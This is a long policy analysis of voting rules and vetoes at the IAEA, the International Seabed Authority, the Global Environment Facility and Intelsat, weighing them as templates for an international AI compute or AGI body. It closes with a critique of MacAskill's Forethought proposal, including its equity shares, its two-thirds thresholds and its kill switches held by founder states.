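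Iran's supporters also had less leverage because ElBaradei's staff had already put the ten projects on hold until the board acted. Withholding their consent would not have restarted the projects. The main choice had been made earlier, when the Security Council's permanent members agreed on which purposes were acceptable and the staff applied those criteria to individual projects. If a compute body had to follow Security Council resolutions, a permanent member could use its veto in the Council to protect a project from sanctions, even if it had no veto in the compute body.

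### Cutting off money for particular countries

The United States has also withheld funding to oppose projects. Section 307 of its Foreign Assistance Act withholds the American share of what international organizations spend in certain countries, and Congress has applied this rule to some of the agency's projects in Cuba and Iran. Congress was concerned about the Bushehr plant, among other things, but the agency's staff let a Bushehr project continue in 2007 because they judged that it directly related to safety.

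Withholding money or compute from one project may achieve little when other members can make up the difference. Suppose a state supplies 300 of a pool's 1,000 chip hours and forbids their use for a rival's project. If the project needs 200 hours, the body can run it on other members' chips and move another project onto the objecting state's. But if the objecting state supplies 700 hours, it can stop any project that needs more than 300. A rule against earmarking would formally remove that power, though the state could still threaten to withdraw all its chips.

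### Who would count as advanced in AI

An AI body that copied the IAEA's formula would first have to choose what to measure. The United States and China would qualify on almost any measure, but on some they are so far ahead that small differences between other states would decide the remaining seats. In a data set of AI supercomputers that the research group Epoch AI published in 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power and China about 15 percent. States sharing the remaining 10 percent or so would compete for eight of the ten seats, and a single large data centre could move a state several places in the ranking.

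Very few states would qualify for a seat by training models. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and three from all of Europe. Chipmaking is also highly concentrated. Belfield notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each type of dual-use nuclear item he considers has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

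| Measure | States with the clearest claims | A likely dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | United States, China | Whether American-owned chips in a Gulf state count for the owner or the host |
| Models trained | United States, China, France | Whether Google DeepMind's work in London counts for Britain |
| Chips made | Taiwan, South Korea, United States, China | Whether Taiwan could join, and whether designing chips counts as making them |

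Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips but is not a UN member, and China would almost certainly oppose its admission, so the body might have no seat for the most important manufacturer. The founders could also count supplies needed to make chips toward a seat, just as the IAEA counts uranium. Australia has a designated seat on the IAEA's board although it has no nuclear power stations. The Netherlands would then have a strong claim, because a Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

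The formula would appeal more to middle-sized AI powers than to the largest. A state with 1 percent of the world's chips could get the same permanent place and single vote as one with 75 percent. The United States would still have only one vote in 35, so it would have the same reason to keep its chips out of the pool as in a body modelled on the General Assembly. The regional seats would help states in Africa and Latin America that have little compute, but only the leading state in each region.

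### Why incumbents keep their seats

The IAEA has expanded its board more readily for a new great power than for poorer states. When China joined in 1984, the board unanimously recommended an additional designated seat, without discussion. Developing countries had by then spent seven years asking for more elected seats for Africa, the Middle East and South Asia. The General Conference did not approve an amendment to add such seats until 1999, and it has still not taken effect.

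The 1999 amendment would enlarge the board from 35 to 43 members. Two thirds of the agency's members must accept it, and only 68 of the required 120 had done so by 2025. At the recent pace of about two a year, the rest would take another 26 years even if the agency admitted no new members. The amendment also requires a list assigning every state to a region, which the General Conference must confirm by 90 percent of the votes. Even this reform would favour the advanced states, since it adds five designated seats and only three elected ones, raising the designated share of the board from 37 to 42 percent.

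States outside the regional groups are even worse off, because they can't compete for the elected seats. The groups decide whom to admit, and twelve states, including Israel, still belong to none. Kazakhstan, the world's largest uranium producer, spent three decades trying to join one. The Far East group admitted it in 2025, after it threatened to run against the Philippines for that group's seat. If a compute body used such groups, they could exclude a state with many chips because its neighbours disliked it.

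India warned in 1956 that a board dominated by a few industrial countries would create a "colonial situation" in the atomic age. The usual reply is that the agency needs the knowledge and cooperation of states that have the technology. Belgium, then a major uranium producer, argued that the agency could not exist without the producers. By 1969 India, which had held a designated seat since the first board, also agreed that the most advanced states should participate continuously.

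Mayhew finds that developed countries have mostly resisted enlarging the board and developing countries have mostly pressed for it. India's change of position suggests that a country's view also depends on whether it has a seat. The argument from cooperation is the stronger part of the reply, because a compute pool depends on owners contributing their chips. Expertise is a weaker reason to give a state a vote, since the agency can hire experts or borrow them from members to assess a project.

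### Proposals for an atomic-style agency for AI

In 2023 several public figures, including UN Secretary-General António Guterres, called for an AI agency modelled on the IAEA. Belfield observes that they offered no substantive plan. Critics objected that states do not agree on the dangers of AI, that software is harder to control than uranium, and that the IAEA itself has failed. He replies that testing can provide evidence about the dangers and that training the most capable models requires large, visible data centres. He also considers the IAEA's record of inspections and agreed standards a success.

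Belfield's proposed International AI Agency would set safety standards, monitor companies and data centres, and help more countries benefit from AI. In describing these tasks, he does not specify a board or a voting rule. He contrasts the agency with an earlier proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues for an International AI Organisation, which would certify whole jurisdictions instead of monitoring individual projects.

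The missing voting rule matters because Belfield would link the agency to an agreement on chip exports. States without AI regulation certified by the agency could not import advanced chips, so refusing a certificate would restrict compute for every developer in the country. If a board like the IAEA's decided by simple majority, a state would need 18 votes if all 35 members voted. A state that made its own chips would still have a supply if it were refused, but one that depended on imports would need enough votes from the board's permanent incumbents or its elected members.

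## The International Seabed Authority and the Global Environment Facility: separate majorities for opposed groups

A reserved seat keeps a state on the board, but the other members can still outvote it. The International Seabed Authority, which controls mining of the ocean floor beyond national waters, and the Global Environment Facility, which funds environmental projects in developing countries, protect minorities differently. They divide their members into groups with different interests, such as donors and recipients, and any one group can block a disputed decision.

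### Four chambers in a council of 36

All parties to the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea belong to the Seabed Authority and sit in its assembly. Exploration applications go to a smaller council, whose voting rules come from the UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994). The assembly elects the council's 36 members from five groups:

| Group | Seats | Who qualifies |
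|---|---|---|
| Consumers | 4 | States with more than 2% of world consumption or net imports of the metals found on the seabed |
| Investors | 4 | States among the eight that have invested most in seabed mining |
| Exporters | 4 | Major net exporters of the same metals from their own territory, including at least two developing states |
| Special interests | 6 | Developing states, such as landlocked, island or very populous ones |
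| Regional seats | 18 | Any state, chosen for geographical balance |

The consumers, the investors and the exporters each form a chamber, and the developing states among the other 24 members form a fourth. A developed state in a regional seat belongs to no chamber, so its vote counts only in the council as a whole.

The council tries to reach consensus first. If that fails, a substantive decision needs two thirds of the members present and voting, and it must not be "opposed by a majority in any one of the chambers". With all 36 members voting, a proposal needs 24 votes, so any 13 members can block it. Three consumers can also block it, as can three investors or three exporters. If developing states hold 14 of the regional seats, the fourth chamber has 20 members, and any 11 of them can block a proposal.

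Each of these vetoes belongs to a group rather than a single state. China accounts for 50.6 percent of world consumption of cobalt, copper, manganese and nickel, according to an official list of eligible states from the International Seabed Authority (2026). In the consumers' chamber it would still have only one vote in four and need two allies to block a decision. The founders of a compute body could dilute a great power's veto in the same way, by putting that power in a chamber with other states. The only member of a chamber could block a decision alone, but blocking would take two states in a chamber of two or three, and three states in a chamber of four or five.

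A state that qualifies for several groups can represent only one. China could stand as a consumer, an investor or a populous developing state, so it has some choice about which group to vote in. The list of states eligible for the investors' chamber dates from 1995 and is out of date. It still includes the United States, which is not a member, and omits Nauru and Tonga, which sponsor mining companies. The secretariat asks for new figures before each election, but only three states replied in 2026, so it did not change the list. A compute body with a chamber for chip owners would need to count the chips itself, because owners who might lose a seat have little reason to report new figures.

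### How two states can save a project

A state agency, or a company with a sponsoring state, submits an exploration plan to the Legal and Technical Commission, which consists of 41 experts elected by the council. If the commission recommends the plan, the council must approve it unless two thirds of the members voting, including a majority in every chamber, reject it. The plan also goes ahead if the council makes no decision within a set period, normally 60 days. The ordinary voting rule applies only when the commission opposes a plan or makes no recommendation.

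| If all 36 members vote | Plan with a recommendation | Plan without one |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest group that can get it approved | 2 members of a four-state chamber | 24 members |
| Smallest group that can stop it | 24 members, with a majority in every chamber | 3 members of a four-state chamber |
| If the council never decides | Goes ahead | Does not go ahead |

Two investors can block the rejection of a recommended plan even if the other 34 members oppose it, because a two-two split in their chamber is not a majority. The commission decides by simple majority, so 21 experts and two states can be enough to approve a project.

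The rule protects applicants from political refusals. Industrialized countries worried that developing states, which had a large majority, would reject their mining companies' applications. In the committee that oversaw Iraq's imports, one member could hold up any contract. Under this rule, by contrast, a bloc can refuse a rival's project only by winning a majority in every chamber, including the one where the rival is likely to have allies. Of the 18 states on the list of eligible investors, 14 hold or sponsor an exploration contract, so the investors on the council have good reason to protect one another's plans.

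### Thirty-one contracts and a disputed extension

The International Seabed Authority's *Status of contracts for exploration and related matters* (2026) lists 31 exploration contracts at the end of January 2026. Nineteen are for nodules (metal-rich lumps on the seabed), eight for sulphide deposits and four for metal-rich crusts. Twenty-one contractors hold these contracts, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). Many of the contractors are governments or state agencies, including those of China, France, Germany, India, Japan, Poland, Russia and South Korea. Others are private companies sponsored by states such as Nauru and Tonga.

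The council has apparently never rejected a plan that the commission recommended, so in practice the commission has decided on each project. This is unsurprising under such a rule, and it doesn't prove that the experts were too lenient. Exploration does much less damage than mining, and applicants can revise a weak plan before the commission decides whether to recommend it.

Environmental groups have long complained that the commission meets mostly in private and that some of its members have worked for contractors. The commission also supervises the contractors whose plans it recommended, so finding a serious breach may mean admitting that its own advice was poor.

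A contract lasts 15 years, and the contractor can then ask for extensions of up to five years each. The council must grant one if the contractor has tried in good faith to carry out its plan but could not finish preparing to mine for reasons beyond its control, or if economic conditions don't yet justify mining. In July 2026 it extended three contracts, held by a German agency, a Chinese agency and Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. NORI's extension was controversial because another subsidiary of The Metals Company had applied to the United States for permission to mine in the same areas without the Authority's approval.

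*Summary of the Thirty-first Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* (Tsioumanis, Davenport and Ovalle, 2026) describes the debate over extending NORI's exploration contract. France, Germany and several others said that the extension should not prejudge an inquiry into whether contractors had broken their obligations. Costa Rica and Chile wanted the council to consider a contractor's past compliance. Greenpeace argued that NORI had used its contract to collect data for the American application. The council still followed the commission's recommendation and extended the contract. According to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026), the Authority had found that NORI met all the criteria for renewal.

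NORI and a sister company, Tonga Offshore Mining, had also taken the Authority to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, an international court, over the inquiry. The court did not order the extension, but it told the Authority to explain to the companies how the inquiry came about, and told both sides not to aggravate the dispute. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes the case as the first judicial test of the limits on the Authority's discretion. Developers with contracts for compute could use a court in the same way, which would protect them from a hostile majority but slow any investigation of what they were training.

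Long contracts can also let applicants hold places they barely use. Tsioumanis and colleagues report that many contractors spent far less than they had planned, and that they blame the lack of rules for commercial mining. One remedy is to make contractors hand back part of their area over time. The German agency gave up 75 percent of one of its areas in 2026. A compute body could likewise take back unused chip hours. This would matter more if its rules made projects hard to refuse.

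### One rule for projects, another for regulations

By July 2026, 46 countries wanted a moratorium or pause on deep-sea mining. They have little chance of stopping a recommended exploration plan, but more power over the regulations for commercial mining, which the council can adopt only by consensus. A single council member can hold up the regulations, which the council still hasn't finished after years of negotiation.

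The 1994 agreement includes a clause meant to stop members from using delay as a veto. If a state whose company intends to apply for a mining permit asks for the regulations, the council has two years to complete them. If it misses the deadline and an application is pending, it must "consider and provisionally approve" the plan under whatever rules and principles exist. Nauru made such a request in 2021, and the council missed the deadline in 2023. Members disagree about whether the clause obliges them to approve an application, and nobody has yet made them decide by submitting one.

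A compute body would need to agree on a safety standard before it opened. Otherwise, if it had an automatic approval clause, states that wanted fewer restrictions could refuse to agree on a standard and wait for applications to be approved without one. If it had no such clause, states that wanted no large training runs could refuse to agree so that none were approved.

### Why the United States stayed outside

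The United States refused to sign the convention in 1982, partly because the Reagan administration thought the Authority's voting rules gave American interests too little influence over decisions. The administration also objected to limits on production, compulsory transfers of technology, and a future conference that could change the seabed rules without American consent. Most industrialized countries did not join either. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the Council* (1994) noted that almost all of the 61 states that had ratified by July 1994 were developing countries.

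The 1994 agreement met most of these objections. It removed the production limits and the compulsory technology transfers, freed members from financing the Authority's own mining arm, and created the present chambers and the reversed vote. It also reserved a seat in the consumers' chamber for the state that had the largest economy when the convention came into force in November 1994, which was the United States. With one ally in that chamber, the United States could prevent the rejection of any recommended plan. It would need two allies to block an ordinary decision, but it could block regulations or a formula for sharing the proceeds on its own, since both require consensus.

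The United States was a provisional member until 1998 but never ratified the convention. Forethought suggests that the Authority lost the United States because the Authority would not accept weighted voting. That explanation fits 1982 better than the years since. Presidents Clinton, George W. Bush and Obama all supported joining under the revised rules. The Senate must approve treaties by a two-thirds vote, and in 2012 thirty-four senators, just enough to block this one, declared their opposition. Opponents objected to paying royalties that an international body would distribute, and many thought that American companies could mine without the convention. More votes on the council would not have addressed either point.

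The second argument is now being tested in practice. A 1980 US law lets the government license American companies to mine the international seabed, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up licensing. In 2026 the responsible agency certified an exploration application from The Metals Company's American subsidiary, and conservation groups challenged the certification in court that September. The company expected a decision on its exploration licence and mining permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* reports that the areas claimed under American law are already comparable in size to those the Authority has licensed.

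Some of these claims cover about 80,000 square kilometres of seabed that the Authority has set aside for its own mining arm and for developing countries. The states that expected to benefit can protest, but a council vote doesn't bind a country that never joined the Authority.

Other law may still bind the United States. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues that the duties to prevent pollution and to assess environmental effects in advance are customary international law, which also applies to non-members. Sediment from mining drifts across licence boundaries, so other states have an interest in how a non-member mines. Even if Mathlouthi is right, those duties limit how the United States may mine but don't give anyone else a vote on whether it does.

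Leaving would be even easier with compute, because a chip owner already has the machines at home, while a mining company has to go to the disputed seabed. A developer can also try both routes at once, as The Metals Company has done with one subsidiary inside the international system and another outside it. A compute body could make developers choose by refusing shared chips to any company whose affiliates break the cap elsewhere, but it would have to write that condition into its contracts from the start.

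### The Environment Facility's two 60 percent majorities

The Global Environment Facility began in 1991 as a pilot programme at the World Bank. Donors wanted votes to be weighted by financial contribution, as at the Bank, while developing countries wanted equal votes, as in the UN General Assembly. Talks on a permanent structure broke down in Cartagena, Colombia, in December 1993, and governments reached a deal in Geneva three months later.

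The deal gave developing and developed countries each a vote count they could win. The Global Environment Facility's council has 32 members, with 16 representing developing countries, 14 representing developed countries, and two representing Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. If they can't reach consensus, a decision needs the support of 60 percent of the participating states, and the supporting states must also have made 60 percent of the total contributions. The Council of the European Union also uses two counts, one of states and one of population.

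With 186 participants, roughly the current number, a proposal needs 112 states, so 75 can block it. There are far more than 75 developing countries, so together they can block any proposal. Donors that have given more than 40 percent of the money can block the second majority, however few they are. No donor has given that much alone, so no single state has a veto. Neither group can pass a proposal without some support from the other.

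Most council members represent several states, as at the IMF, but they may cast each state's vote separately. A small country's vote therefore need not count in favour of a project it opposes. The voting rule also counts contributions cumulatively, so a donor keeps the weight it earned from past payments.

The council has apparently never used the double majority, because it has always reached consensus. The rule may be working well, since neither side gains much by forcing a vote that the other can block. But the big disputes may also have moved to the talks, held about every four years, where donors renegotiate their contributions and discuss priorities and reforms. A donor that dislikes the council's decisions can pay less next time, much as large payers have withheld money from the UN, and no majority of recipients can stop it.

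### A formula instead of a vote

The largest change to come out of those talks was a formula. The United States pressed for money to follow countries' performance, and in 2005 the council agreed to divide the money for biodiversity and climate projects this way. Only the higher-ranked countries got allocations of their own, while the others drew on a shared sum. A new system in 2010 gave every eligible country its own allocation and also covered land degradation. It calculated a score for each country from three measures:

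country score = (potential environmental benefit)^0.8 × (performance)^1.0 × (GDP per person index)^−0.04

The facility then divided the money in proportion to these scores, with minimum and maximum amounts for individual countries. A country that offers ten times the environmental benefit of an otherwise identical country has a score 10^0.8, or about 6.3, times as high. Doubling a country's performance doubles its score, while doubling its GDP per person lowers it by only about 3 percent. The facility later changed the exponent on GDP per person to −0.08 and then to −0.12, so that doubling a country's GDP per person now lowers its score by about 8 percent. Changing this one exponent therefore moved money from richer recipients to poorer ones in every later round, without a vote on any project.

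The formula has covered roughly half of the facility's money, and the rest goes to regional and global programmes and other purposes. A country still has to propose projects, which the council approves, usually in large packages. But a rival that persuaded the council to refuse one project would gain little, because the country could propose another using the same allocation.

Whoever measures performance gains influence instead. In the 2010 version, World Bank staff's ratings of each country's policies and institutions made up most of the performance score. Recipients had refused to give donors control through weighted votes, yet their allocations now depended partly on judgements from a bank where donors hold most of the votes. Ratings are at least harder than votes to manipulate for a single project, because they apply to everything the country does.

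For a compute pool, a similar formula might count population, the number of researchers and the chips each state supplied. Each choice of what to count would clearly favor some states, so states would fight hard over the formula, but only once every few years instead of over every project. A large training run might need more hours than any small state receives. States could combine their allocations, which would bring back bargaining among the partners but give outsiders no say.

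A formula is better suited to sharing access to compute than to setting a safety cap. It sets each state's hours without assessing whether a run is safe, so a body worried about dangerous models would still have to review the largest projects.

### Groups for compute

The reversed vote would be a poor way to do that review. If experts recommended a large training run, two chip owners could approve it over everyone else's objections, and it would be approved automatically if the deadline passed without a decision. That may be acceptable for a climate model, where a wrong approval wastes some computing time. For a run that might be dangerous, the body would rely almost entirely on its experts, whose evidence would come largely from the developer.

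Separate majorities work best when the main conflict is between groups, such as donors and recipients, but in AI the two largest chip owners are rivals. If states supplied chips in proportion to the AI supercomputers that Epoch AI counted in 2025, the United States would provide about 75 percent and China about 15 percent. Under a rule requiring 60 percent of members and 60 percent of contributions, the United States would have a veto because no proposal could reach the contribution threshold without it. China would have no veto, so the United States could get any American project approved over Chinese objections with the support of 60 percent of members.

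Putting the United States and China in a chamber of four owners would take away the American veto without giving China one. Each would need two allies in the chamber to block the other's projects under the ordinary rule, but only one to get its own recommended projects approved under the reversed vote. If the chamber contained only the two of them, they could block a project together, but neither could block the other's projects alone. If China would join only with a guarantee that it could stop American projects, the founders would have to give it its own chamber, which is in effect a veto, and the United States would almost certainly ask for the same.

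## Intelsat, and the proposal to copy it for advanced AI

A great power that owns most of the chips has little reason to join a body where it has one vote among many, and its allies have little reason to join one that it runs alone. The founders of Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites, faced a similar problem in 1964. They gave the United States enough votes to decide routine matters alone but required it to win support from other members on important ones. William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, has proposed an international AI project modelled on Intelsat.

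### Votes based on telephone traffic

Each Intelsat member had a quota, a percentage that set its share of the costs, the ownership and the votes. The negotiators based quotas on how much each country was likely to use the satellites, which they estimated mainly from forecasts of long-distance telephone traffic in 1968. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres. That raised the American share because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

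Forethought puts the original American share at 60.1 percent and its guaranteed minimum at 50.5 percent. The official text, Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gives the United States 61.0 percent, and with that figure the listed quotas add up to exactly 100. New members could take up to 17 percent in total, and the original members' quotas would shrink in proportion. New members could not reduce the American share below 83 percent of 61, or about 50.6 percent.

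The quotas were based on a forecast, so they soon diverged from members' actual use. In October 1967 the US government expected a "substantial imbalance" between quotas and use by 1969, according to its proposal in *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969*.

### Which allies the United States needed

The committee that ran Intelsat tried to decide unanimously. If it could not, most questions needed only a majority of the votes cast, which the United States had by itself. Fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, the budget, large contracts, launches, user charges and the terms for new members, needed at least 12.5 more votes than the largest member had. The other members could not reach that total without the United States, so it could veto these decisions.

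If the committee could not agree within 60 days, the requirement fell from 12.5 extra votes to 8.5 for some of these decisions. On the original quotas, the United States could reach the two thresholds with these allies:

| Allies voting with the United States | Their votes | Enough for 12.5? | Enough for 8.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 8.4 | No | No |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | No | Yes |
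| France and West Germany | 12.2 | No | Yes |
| Britain and France | 14.5 | Yes | Yes |

Besides the United States, the only original members outside Europe were Canada, Australia and Japan. The higher threshold therefore required some European support, but the lower one did not. Forethought reports that the United States had insisted on bringing these three countries into the negotiations as a counterweight to the Europeans, who bargained as a bloc. The three countries' combined votes exactly matched the lower threshold, probably by design.

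The lower threshold applied only to choosing the satellite for the first global system and to the budgets, contracts and launches needed to put that system into service. If the Europeans all objected to a launch, they could delay it for two months but not stop it. A compute body could use a similar clause to give opponents time to examine a training run without letting them block it permanently. The clause would help a majority holder most, since that member could wait for the lower threshold to apply.

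A quorum rule gave the allies some further protection. The committee could meet only if the members present together had at least 8.5 more votes than the largest member, so the United States could not meet and pass decisions alone. If only the United States and Britain had attended, they would have been 0.1 votes short of a quorum.

New members could have weakened the Europeans' position, because the thresholds stayed the same while the original quotas shrank. If newcomers had taken the full 17 percent and all had seats on the committee, they could have supplied the 12.5 extra votes without Europe. The founders of a compute body would need to check for this when deciding how many votes to sell to later members.

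Intelsat's closest equivalent to an allocation decision was giving satellite capacity to particular users, which was not among the fourteen protected decisions. The United States could outvote everyone else on it, though the committee had to meet users' requests as far as feasible and take quotas into account. This power mattered little when the committee had enough capacity for everyone who would pay. If AI projects need more chip hours than are available, it could matter more than all fourteen protected decisions.

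### COMSAT, contracts and rockets

Most of the committee's decisions were unanimous, according to Forethought, but the allies probably bargained with the likely result of a vote in mind, as states do in other bodies that seldom vote.

The United States also supplied Intelsat's manager, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company that Congress created in 1962. The same company cast the American votes. The U.S. president appointed three of its fifteen directors. COMSAT prepared the budgets, recommended which satellites to build, evaluated bids and selected contractors. The committee had to approve contracts above $500,000, but it worked from COMSAT's evaluation.

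Contracts caused friction because members wanted both cheap satellites and work for their own industries. COMSAT and the committee had to seek the best equipment at the best price, and were to spread work among members in proportion to their quotas only when bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery. American companies had far more experience and won most of the early work, but European governments wanted their own companies to learn how to build satellites. A European company's chances therefore depended heavily on whether COMSAT judged its bid comparable.

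In return, members could use inventions made under the contracts for the satellite system without paying royalties. An AI project could offer its members similar rights to its training methods, though those methods would be much more sensitive than most satellite parts.

The United States also had influence that did not depend on votes, because its allies needed American rockets to launch their satellites. In the Office of Telecommunications Management's memorandum *INTELSAT Conference* (November 1968), White House officials advised refusing to launch any communications satellite that conflicted with Intelsat's objectives. They feared that if Canada got a launch for a domestic satellite, France would immediately ask for the same help with Symphonie, a Franco-German project. An American rocket eventually launched Symphonie in 1974, and Europe flew its own rocket, Ariane, in 1979.

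A state that controls the supply of AI chips could similarly discourage its allies from building a rival pool. As with the rockets, doing so would also give those allies a reason to develop their own supply.

### How the United States lost its majority

The 1964 agreement was explicitly temporary. The United States got control early, when it wanted to choose the type of satellite, and in exchange promised to negotiate permanent terms a few years later. All sides expected the American lead in satellites to shrink by then, strengthening the Europeans' position.

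In October 1967, the United States proposed limiting any member to 50 percent of the votes and requiring two thirds for every substantive decision. It would have lost the power to pass decisions alone but kept its veto as long as it had more than a third of the votes. The Europeans went further in October 1968, asking that no single country, and no combination of the two or three largest, be able to impose or prevent a decision by its weight.

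American officials soon concluded that they could not get a permanent veto. *INTELSAT Conference Issues* (Doyle and Miller, 1968), a US government position paper, discusses what the United States might get in return for giving it up, such as several more years with COMSAT as manager. The paper favours barring vetoes by one, two or three members over cutting American votes. Under such a rule, the United States would keep its full weight for passing proposals and could almost certainly find a couple of other countries to help it block one.

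Doyle and Miller also advised giving each government one vote at the conference that would write the new terms. They thought a demand for weighted votes would look like proof that the United States meant to dominate Intelsat. The United States, which had a majority on the committee, chose not to seek one in the negotiations over the committee's future.

The permanent terms took effect in 1973. Under the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), no governor on the new board could cast more than 40 percent of the votes, and the other governors divided any excess equally. For example, if the board had 21 governors and American use of the system would have earned 50 percent of the votes without the cap, each of the other 20 governors would gain half a percentage point. A governor with 1 percent would rise to 1.5 percent, while one with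 10 percent would rise only to 10.5 percent.

If the board could not agree unanimously, a substantive decision needed the approval of either at least four governors with two thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors regardless of their voting weight. With 40 percent of the votes, the United States alone could block the first route but not the second. It needed three other governors to block a decision and at least three to pass one, as the Europeans had asked.

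The agreement also separated general rules from particular decisions. All members met, with one vote each, and set the rules for dividing satellite capacity by a two-thirds majority. The board, where votes were weighted, applied those rules, but it also made the recommendations on which the members voted. A compute body could likewise let all states vote equally on who may apply for chip hours and let the main suppliers vote by weight on individual projects. The small states would have to make the eligibility rules fairly precise, or the suppliers could interpret them as they liked.

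In 1979, a director general chosen by the board replaced COMSAT as manager. Wear (1995), the organization's general counsel, wrote in *INTELSAT* that consensus had been manageable while members shared the goal of carrying basic telephone traffic. By the 1990s, however, some members had to supply satellite capacity to companies that competed with them at home. Intelsat became a private company in 2001. Members of an AI project would probably have conflicting interests from the start, because their companies already compete.

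### Votes based on use of compute

After 1973, Intelsat based members' shares on their measured use of its satellites instead of a forecast. If compute is scarce, that rule could let a majority keep itself in power. Suppose a state uses 510 of a pool's 1,000 chip hours in one year and gets 51 percent of the votes for the next. If decisions require a simple majority, it can approve enough of its own projects to use 510 hours again or raise its use to 700.

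The danger was smaller at Intelsat because members had to invest in proportion to their use, and because when satellites had spare capacity, a member could use more without taking any from others. The 1973 rules also counted only some kinds of use towards votes, mainly international public services such as telephone and television. A compute body could similarly count hours spent on public research but not on commercial training runs. EuroHPC does the opposite of Intelsat, basing a member's access on its payments.

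### MacAskill's design

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill outlines a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. He presents it as a work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and four countries that matter to the chip supply chain: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to do the work. Votes would be proportional to equity, which is each member's share of the ownership:

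| Holder | Equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| States in good standing | 10%, half divided equally and half by population |
| Other buyers | 23%, with no votes for companies |

To be in good standing, an outside state must not attack members, for example by hacking, or train very large models without permission. States that lose this status are cut off from AI-related trade. China could buy in as a non-founding member, and MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group partly to make China more likely to join.

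Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes. The United States can block any of these, because everyone else together has only 48 percent, but it needs another 14.7 percentage points to pass one. With all the other founders it reaches 67 percent, a third of a point more than it needs.

Despite that margin, the United States would need the founding allies only if everyone else voted no. It could pass a major decision against the other eight founders by winning over a rich state that had bought 15 percent of the equity, such as a Gulf monarchy. It would have more control than it had at Intelsat after 1973, when it could neither pass nor block a substantive decision alone.

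The states in good standing would have very little influence. If nearly every country qualified, India would get roughly 1 percent of the equity and most others far less. Only countries with more than 1 percent of the investment would get board seats, and the design does not specify who would vote on behalf of the rest.

### Equity without votes

Companies can buy equity but cannot vote it, and the project would sell the 23 percent in stages. The draft treaty does not specify how to count shares that carry no votes or have no owner yet. If the two-thirds rule ignores them, the American share of the votes depends on who has bought the equity:

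| Who has bought the 23% | Equity that carries votes | American share of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| States have bought all of it | 100% | 52% |
| States have bought half and companies half | 88.5% | 58.8% |
| Companies have bought all of it, or nobody has bought any | 77% | 67.5% |

In the last case the United States could pass major decisions alone, perhaps from the first day, before the project had sold anything. The founders could prevent this by requiring major decisions to have the support of two thirds of all equity, whether or not it carried votes. The United States would then need at least 4.7 points from other founders, even if it had the votes of every state in good standing.

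MacAskill's summary includes a second requirement that would also solve the problem. Two thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, would have to agree to a major decision. The United States would need five other founders to pass a decision, and any four founders could block one without the United States. But the draft treaty in the appendix omits this rule and requires only two thirds of the votes.

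Four founders with average shares would together have about 7.5 percent of the votes. They could stop the project from releasing a model under the summary's rule, but under the draft treaty they would fall far short of the required third of the votes. Allies negotiating such a treaty should care more about this clause than about a few extra percentage points of equity.

### What the United States could decide alone

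The draft treaty's major decisions include which company develops the AI, what values it may have, when to deploy it and whether to publish its weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned). They also include amendments, enforcement and the exclusion of willing members.

A member that wants to train a model outside the project with more than 10^27 operations needs the project's permission, and must accept oversight to show that the model will not be able to automate much of AI research. The draft treats this approval as an ordinary decision, so the United States could apparently approve an American company's run and refuse a Japanese one without any other member's support. It could apparently also raise or lower the 10^27 limit, which the draft allows the project to adjust.

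Other members might dispute this reading. The list begins with "include", so it may be incomplete, and they could argue that permission to train is a matter of enforcement. But they would be arguing this to a board where the United States had most of the votes.

The proposal intentionally gives the United States some control over daily business. Forethought describes the core idea as giving other countries meaningful influence over a relatively small number of decisions. American control makes sense for hiring staff or buying electricity. Deciding who may train a large model is harder to regard as daily business, because it determines which countries may have advanced AI programmes of their own.

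Even on a protected matter, the United States may get its way if the default outcome is the one it wants. For example, it can block a decision on whether a state is in good standing, because that counts as a major decision. If outside states have good standing until a vote removes it, the United States can protect a friend that breaks the rules. If they need a vote to obtain it, the United States can keep a rival cut off from AI-related trade by refusing consent.

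### Checks built into the hardware

MacAskill proposes two restraints on the United States in addition to votes. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. The leaders of all founding members would also have access to kill switches, in case the United States tried to take full control after the project built AGI.

If each leader could use the switches alone, New Zealand would have a physical veto despite having perhaps 1 or 2 percent of the votes. But shutting down the machines would stop everyone's work, including New Zealand's, so the threat would be believable only if the danger were very serious. The switches might deter a takeover, but they would do little to help a founder that thought the board had unfairly favored an American project over its own.

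MacAskill accepts that the United States might refuse such an arrangement. He mentions a milder version in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own share. Founders with few chips would then have a weaker threat, and the United States could keep its own chips running.

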